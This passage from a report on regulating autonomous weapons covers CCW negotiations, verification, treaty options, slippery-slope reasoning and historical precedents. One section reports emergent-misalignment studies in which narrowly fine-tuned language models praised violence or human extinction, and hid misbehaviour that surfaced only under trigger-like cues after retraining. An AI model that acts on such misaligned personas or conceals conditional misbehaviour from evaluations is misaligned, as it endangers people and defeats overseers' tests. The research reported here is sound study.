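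By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the 2028 proposal in square brackets to show they had not agreed on them. On Friday, the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, supporters gave up the promise of a protocol and then the promise that the instrument would be binding. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

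The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Under the agreed mandate, the expert group has two years to draw up an instrument by consensus and recommend a legal status for it. According to Anews, the group may recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement". In Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, dismisses it as two more years of delay.

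The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may not matter much, since delegates will have to argue over a text either way. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is worse, because a list of voluntary good practices would now satisfy the mandate. Still, the group now has to produce an instrument rather than only elements, and the United States accepted two years although it wanted five.

### Whether anyone could verify a ban

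A common objection to a ban is that nobody could check whether governments obeyed it. An inspector can count missiles, but an army could turn a permitted gun robot into a banned one with a software update that leaves no outward sign.

Suppose an army declares 10,000 steered gun robots and has secretly given 500 of them software that picks human targets. Inspectors who could read the software in 60 robots chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 500. But the army could wait until the inspectors had left and then update all 10,000.

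Governments are also unlikely to let inspectors read the software. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Türkiye makes armed drones and has commercial and military secrets to protect.

Supporters of a ban can reply that it could cover use as well as possession. Use sometimes leaves evidence, such as the missing antenna on the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. But an army that wanted to cheat could leave an antenna on the drone and switch it off.

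Large programmes are also hard to keep secret. Before an army relied on thousands of robots to choose targets, it would need to test them, train soldiers to work near them and write orders for their use. Many people would know, and some might talk or be captured. The programme would probably be exposed eventually, though a dozen modified drones might not be.

A treaty could make investigations easier by requiring each armed robot to keep a sealed log of its operator's commands. After a suspicious death, a neutral body could open the log and see whether anyone had ordered the shot. The December draft had only a weaker provision, under which states would investigate incidents themselves. A government could still destroy or forge a log, though a missing log would be suspicious.

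The best reply is that rules can be useful even when nobody can verify that everyone obeys them. The law of war forbids soldiers to murder prisoners although no inspector watches each soldier, and the CCW's ban on blinding lasers also came without inspectors. A ban on robots that hunt people would change what law-abiding armies buy and train for, and would give companies a clear reason to refuse orders. It would do much less for a country that expects its enemy to cheat. The objection therefore weakens the argument that a ban would end an arms race, but not the argument that it would reduce the number of armies using such robots.

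### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to make rules elsewhere. Another option is to use the CCW itself. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, which is 65 of the 128, can have the UN call a conference on a new protocol and invite all states. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. But some of them might not force a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States, and the conference might still have to adopt its protocol by consensus.

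The other possibility is a separate treaty. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, or willing governments could meet by themselves, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. No opponent could then delete the ban on targeting people, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out.

Singapore's delegate warned in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa wants a treaty but advised against moving the talks, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. Russia, which would lose its veto in other forums, called them counterproductive.

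Singapore is right that a separate treaty would not keep such robots off the battlefields where they are most likely to appear. It could still stop dozens of countries from buying them and companies in those countries from supplying parts. The threat of such a treaty could also put pressure on the talks in Geneva. If supporters made clear that they would leave in 2028 unless the expert group produced a binding protocol, Russia and the United States would have to choose between helping to write that protocol and facing a stricter treaty written without them. They might not mind the stricter treaty much if they never meant to join it, so the threat would work best on governments that care what their allies and suppliers think.

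## How a wartime exception affects later decisions

Any treaty on autonomous weapons is probably years away, so for now governments decide case by case whether a robot may kill people. Many critics of wartime exceptions mainly fear that once an army has lifted the rule against machines killing people for a good reason, somebody will lift it again for a worse one.

This is a slippery slope argument. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines such slopes broadly, to include any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision you oppose. For robots, the first decision might be to let them choose human targets in a war of survival, and the later one to let them do so in a small war abroad or in a city's police force.

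On this definition, the claim is about probability. The law article *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* likewise holds that one step makes the next more likely but not inevitable. Volokh points out that even if a sensible line exists, the outcome depends on whether other people will draw it. It is therefore not enough to reply that a war and a police raid are obviously different.

### How one exception can lead to another

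A reason for making an exception may also apply to cases outside it. Suppose a parliament lets robots choose targets on one stretch of the front because the enemy has invaded, all civilians have left and jamming has made remote control impossible. Ten years later, an official wants to use the robots against smugglers in mountains where radios don't work. If people remember only that remote control was impossible, the old decision will seem to support the new use.

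Volokh gives a real example of this kind of forgetting. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. One reason was that telephone users know the company keeps such records for its own purposes. That reason did not fit the internet, but it had dropped out of the debate by 2001, when Congress considered tracking people's internet use and both sides discussed the ruling.

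Equipment that a government buys for one purpose can also make the next use cheaper. Volokh imagines a city voting on street cameras. Some voters want no cameras, some want cameras without face recognition, and most would like face recognition too. But in each of the two groups that like cameras, 30 percent think the cameras cost too much. The table shows the share of all voters who would support each proposal.

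| What voters want | Buy cameras without face recognition | Buy cameras with face recognition | Add face recognition to cameras already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras (20%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras without face recognition (20%) | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition (60%) | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total support | 56% | 42% | 60% |

The city would reject the full system at the start, but it would accept the limited one and later upgrade it because the expensive part would already be in place. Nobody has to change their mind about privacy for this to happen. Similarly, after a war a government might own 10,000 armed robots with target-selection software, and a police force could have some for little more than the cost of transport. The army would also have learned how to operate them, and Volokh counts this learning as another cost that the first decision removes.

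Attitudes may also change to match practice. Volokh argues that someone who knows little about a drug can reasonably treat a ban as evidence that the drug is dangerous, if they think legislators are usually right. He expects this effect to be strongest on complicated questions, where people have no firm opinion and trust the institution that decided. Autonomous weapons are complicated, and many people trust their army. However, respondents to Jungherr and colleagues' survey strongly supported human control in principle, so they may be harder to sway.

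Attitudes can also shift because a limited exception makes a wider one look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the participants chose a mid-range camera over a cheap one. When the researchers added an expensive camera, 72 percent chose the mid-range one. A government that already used autonomous robots at the front could present their use along its whole border as a compromise between using them only at the front and using them throughout the country.

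Courts and states can cite an exception as a precedent. A future US government could cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic if another company refused to drop a limit on its model. Precedents can matter even more between states, because customary international law develops from what states do and accept as lawful. If several armies let robots hunt infantry and no government protests, the next army can argue that the law allows it.

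Engineers who retrain a model to help attack people might unintentionally make it more willing to cause harm elsewhere. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one doesn't require anyone to make a second decision. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", the government similarly makes it possible for robots to kill when it removes only their duty to rescue people.

### How likely the end of the slope is

The usual objection to slippery slope arguments is that several steps can each be likely even though all of them together are unlikely. Suppose a country lets robots choose human targets in what it regards as a supreme emergency, keeps the permission after the ceasefire, uses the robots in a smaller conflict abroad and finally gives them to its police. If each step has a 70 percent chance once the country has taken the one before, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

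If each step instead makes the next one easier, so that the chances are 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent, the country has about a 48 percent chance of ending up with such police robots. The mechanisms described above are reasons to expect some increase of this kind, but nobody knows how large it would be.

The calculation is slightly different for a government deciding on the first step, because going ahead makes that step certain. The chance that the other three all follow is then 34 percent with constant chances and 68 percent with rising ones. The government should compare this with the baseline chance that the police would get such robots anyway, since it could buy them without using them in a war first. With constant chances, the exception adds 24 percentage points if the baseline is 10 percent, but only 4 if it is 30 percent.

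Someone can think a wartime exception is unlikely to lead to police robots that kill and still have good reason to refuse it, because even a modest increase in that risk can outweigh the lives saved. Suppose, with invented figures, that the exception saves 1,000 soldiers in the present war and that such police robots, if permitted, would one day wrongly kill 5,000 people. If the exception makes their use 24 percentage points more likely, it adds 1,200 expected deaths, which is more than the number of soldiers it saves. If it makes their use 4 points more likely, it adds 200.

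Volokh accepts that refusing may lead to bad decisions later, just as agreeing may. An army that refused even remotely controlled gun robots might lose so much ground that its government abandoned every limit at once. He also notes that people accept having police forces, although creating one can be the first step towards a police state. The risk of a slippery slope counts against the first decision, but that decision may still be worth making.

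### Submarines and merchant ships

Submarine warfare seems to be a clear case of a broken rule that stayed broken. In the First World War, Germany declared zones in which its submarines sank merchant ships, including neutral ones, and Britain declared zones in retaliation. After the war, governments tried to restore the older limits. A treaty of 1922 never took effect, but several naval powers agreed on rules in 1930, and the London Protocol of 1936, which Germany joined, made them permanent. Under these rules, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had brought the passengers, crew and ship's papers to safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search.

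The rules broke down again soon after the Second World War began. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal judged Karl Dönitz, the admiral who had commanded Germany's submarines. According to its judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, British merchant ships reported the positions of submarines they sighted, and on 1 October 1939 Britain announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. The tribunal therefore did not find Dönitz guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships.

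The Nuremberg tribunal judged attacks on neutral ships differently from attacks on armed British merchant ships. Germany had accepted the 1936 London Protocol on submarine warfare knowing that both sides in the First World War had declared zones where they sank ships without warning. The tribunal also held that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew should let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope" (text on PHDN). It concluded that Dönitz had violated the Protocol.

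But the tribunal did not take these violations into account when sentencing him. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the American admiral Chester Nimitz's confirmation that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. CIMSEC's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* puts his sentence at ten years in prison.

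Two of the mechanisms seem to have operated here. The argument that merchant ships could be attacked because they helped the enemy's navy had some merit for armed British ships, but German submarines also sank neutral ships. The Allies' own conduct then acted as a precedent, sparing Dönitz any punishment for breaking this rule. The rule formally remained in force, but later admirals could see that they might go unpunished for breaking it if the enemy broke it too.

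However, the rule might have failed without any earlier exception. A submarine has no room for a ship's passengers and is easy to destroy on the surface, so a captain who followed the Protocol gave up most of the weapon's value. The United States is the best evidence for this explanation. It had entered the First World War largely because of German submarine attacks and had no earlier exception of its own to extend, yet it abandoned the rule within a day when it needed its submarines against Japan.

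### Poison gas and blinding lasers

Poison gas is evidence against the idea that one exception always leads to more. In 1899 many states agreed not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gases. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, and soon both sides were using gas on a large scale. They built factories, trained specialist troops and came to treat gas as an ordinary part of the war. Almost every way in which an exception can lead to more was present, but armies used much less gas in the Second World War than in the First.

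The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, and in the Second World War the main powers in Europe kept large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, which the Americans had brought in case Germany used gas first. The next summer Winston Churchill asked his military staff to consider using gas against Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate.

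The restraint on using gas had limits. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Nazi Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers while holding back gas at the front. Fear of retaliation therefore probably explains more of the restraint than respect for the rule does, although the ban made clear what would count as a violation. Gas also drifted with the wind and slowed the army using it, so generals who gave it up lost much less than submarine captains who gave up surprise attacks.

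Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had come to depend on them, so no large group of officers or manufacturers had a strong interest in keeping them. A Chinese company offered such a weapon for sale in 1995, and the US Army had been developing portable lasers that could damage eyes. In October of that year, the members of the CCW agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

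The ban also left armies most of what they wanted from lasers, which they may still use to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily. The case shows that governments can agree to give up a new weapon early if other tools do nearly the same job. But they acted before any wartime exception, so it doesn't show whether they could have restored a rule that armies had already broken.

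### From the army to the police

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded seven. Police cornered him in a building, and negotiations over several hours failed. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a paper for the US Congress, describes what happened next. The police chief asked his tactical team for a plan that would not put more officers at risk. The team sent a bomb disposal robot with a pound of explosive to the other side of a wall from Johnson and set off the explosive, killing him. This was reportedly the first time that American police had used a ground robot to kill a suspect.

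People controlled the robot remotely and made every decision, so the case concerns arming a machine rather than letting it choose a target. Fortune (2016) reported that the two models the police might have used had both been used by the military for bomb disposal, and that neither was designed for use against people. The police only had to give the robot an explosive to carry to turn it into a weapon.

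Dallas shows how cheap equipment makes new uses possible. Between 2006 and 2014, according to James, the US Department of Defense passed 479 bomb disposal robots to police forces. Police already had the machines for a good purpose, so nobody needed to persuade a city to buy one for killing. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers who killed Johnson, as CBS News reported in *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. That decision may have been right, since Johnson had killed five people and was still dangerous, but it also gave other police forces a precedent.

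Some experts told reporters that killing from a safe distance would make police more willing to kill, and that officers might stop trying to end standoffs peacefully. Others thought the situation in Dallas was so unusual that few police forces would ever do the same. One compared the robot to a sniper's rifle, which also kills from a distance and had been used by police for decades.

Six years later, San Francisco came close to making such attacks official policy. A new California law required police forces to list certain military-style equipment and get approval to use it. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed robots to use potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The police chief called this a "last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled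 Robots* (2022). The police wanted to be able to attach explosives to the robots, as Dallas had done, but did not plan to fit guns.

Protesters gathered outside City Hall, and a week after the first vote the supervisors unanimously banned lethal robots for the time being. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) adds that they sent the question back to a committee, so they could still allow such robots later. Police in nearby Oakland had wanted robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

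These cases give the slippery slope argument modest support. The Dallas case made the idea of police killing with robots familiar, and San Francisco then considered a policy allowing it. But by the end of 2022 American police had still rarely used robots to confront or kill suspects, and San Francisco's supervisors backed down within a week. The robots the city's police kept for inspecting dangerous buildings and removing bombs are still easy to arm, so the ban works only if the police obey it.

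### What retraining did to language models

Researchers can test the retraining mechanism directly by training the same AI model in two different ways and comparing the results. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

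Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's group used 6,000 training examples. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48, so most of its answers were still acceptable.

The most relevant results for armies come from the comparison groups. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code when the requests gave a harmless educational reason. The code in that second group was just as insecure as the code that produced the effect, so the apparent purpose seems to have made the difference. If so, training a model to help with lawful attacks might cause less spillover than training it to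 help with murder.

That reassurance is fairly weak. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model, the versions trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. The test covered only one model and the rates were low, but the result means an army could not assume that giving a good reason in the training data would stop the effects from spreading.

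One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that narrow harmful training strengthens the bad ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found internal patterns that fit this account, including one for a "toxic persona". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared such patterns with a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Human writing also contains many disciplined soldiers who spare prisoners, so military training might strengthen a better character, though nobody seems to have tested this.

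An army that lifts a constraint during a war might be able to train it back in afterwards with a small number of examples, but this could leave a problem that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a model's normal behaviour. However, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that were trained to write insecure code and then retrained on 10,000 harmless examples. These models behaved well on standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues related to code.

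The same team trained models on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Neither prompt was about recipes, but the fishing trip, like the harmful training data, involved fish.

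By analogy, a model that learned to approve attacks only in war might behave well in an office but badly in a police operation with armed men, uniforms and radio calls. This is speculation, since recipes and code are very different from combat. But it suggests that an army should look for trouble in situations that resemble war, because tests in situations unrelated to fighting could miss it.

Models also differ greatly in how much harmful training changes their behaviour in other areas. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 sets of harmful examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in areas outside the training. They scored the average change from 0, for none, to 1, for the worst possible. The scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral-3-14B's score may reflect lost ability, and the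 training method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8-27B to change it much. They trained each model only once on each set, so chance may explain some of the differences.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) relays the further objection that laboratory training is unrealistic, because real training rarely consists of narrow data alone. Critics say researchers should mix in harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues did this with insecure code, and the mixing made the misalignment much harder to see but did not remove it. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when it had to use a code-like format.

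None of these experiments tested a military model or a robot. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military language models, shows why an army might want to retrain one. Some commercial models refused to answer questions about lawful military rules, apparently because of words such as "engage" or "hostile intent". The benchmark counts every such refusal as a failure. If an army retrained a model to stop refusing, the model's score could improve while its behaviour changed elsewhere, and the refusal score would not measure that change.

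A proper test would compare three copies of the same model. One would receive no extra training, one would train on lawful military tasks, and one would train on civilian tasks of the same length. All three would then answer the same questions about policing, medicine and crowd control, some worded in military language. If only the military copy became more willing to recommend force against civilians, that would be good evidence that a wartime exception affects later decisions. Armies may have run such tests, but they can't reassure the public with results they keep secret.

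### Where restraint held or returned

Restraint was most successful where it required giving up little. Armies could fight without gas, which was hard to control, and the ban on blinding lasers still let them use all other military lasers. San Francisco's police could still send a robot to look around a building. The submarine rule was much harder to follow, because a captain who obeyed it risked losing his submarine.

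Robots that choose their own targets could fall on either side of this divide. A robot that guards a trench and is controlled through a fibre-optic cable loses little if an operator has to approve each shot. A drone that flies 200 kilometres through jamming may be useless under the same rule. If the earlier cases are a guide, a rule for the trench robot is likely to last, while a rule for the drone will face the same pressure as the London Protocol. The ICRC's proposal would ease some of this pressure, because the drone could still attack tanks and radars.

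Fear of retaliation also helped prevent gas attacks, at least between enemies of similar strength. It did not protect the Ethiopians whom Italy gassed, and it would do little to protect protesters or lightly armed rebels from a government's robots. Courts, voters or other countries would have to protect them.

Restraint was also easier where the line was clear. Soldiers can usually tell that an enemy has used gas, and the supervisors in San Francisco could ban lethal robots in a sentence that everyone understood. It is much harder to see whether a person or a program chose a robot's target. Governments would therefore find it easier to keep a ban on arming police robots than a rule about how armed robots' software may work.

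Timing mattered for blinding lasers, which governments banned before armies had built units and careers around them. Most armed ground robots in Ukraine still appear to be under remote control, so governments can still limit autonomous ones before they become an ordinary part of every army. It may already be too late to limit remotely controlled gun robots in this way. Governments can also give up a weapon after using it on a huge scale, as they did with poison gas, but that took a terrible war and an enemy that could retaliate.

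San Francisco's reversal depended on a procedure that other governments could copy. California law required the police to ask for permission in public before they used the equipment, so opponents could protest beforehand and elected officials had to answer them. In Dallas, the police improvised and the public found out afterwards. James suggested in 2016 that Congress could attach conditions to robots that the military passes to the police. One condition could be a public vote before any police force arms them.
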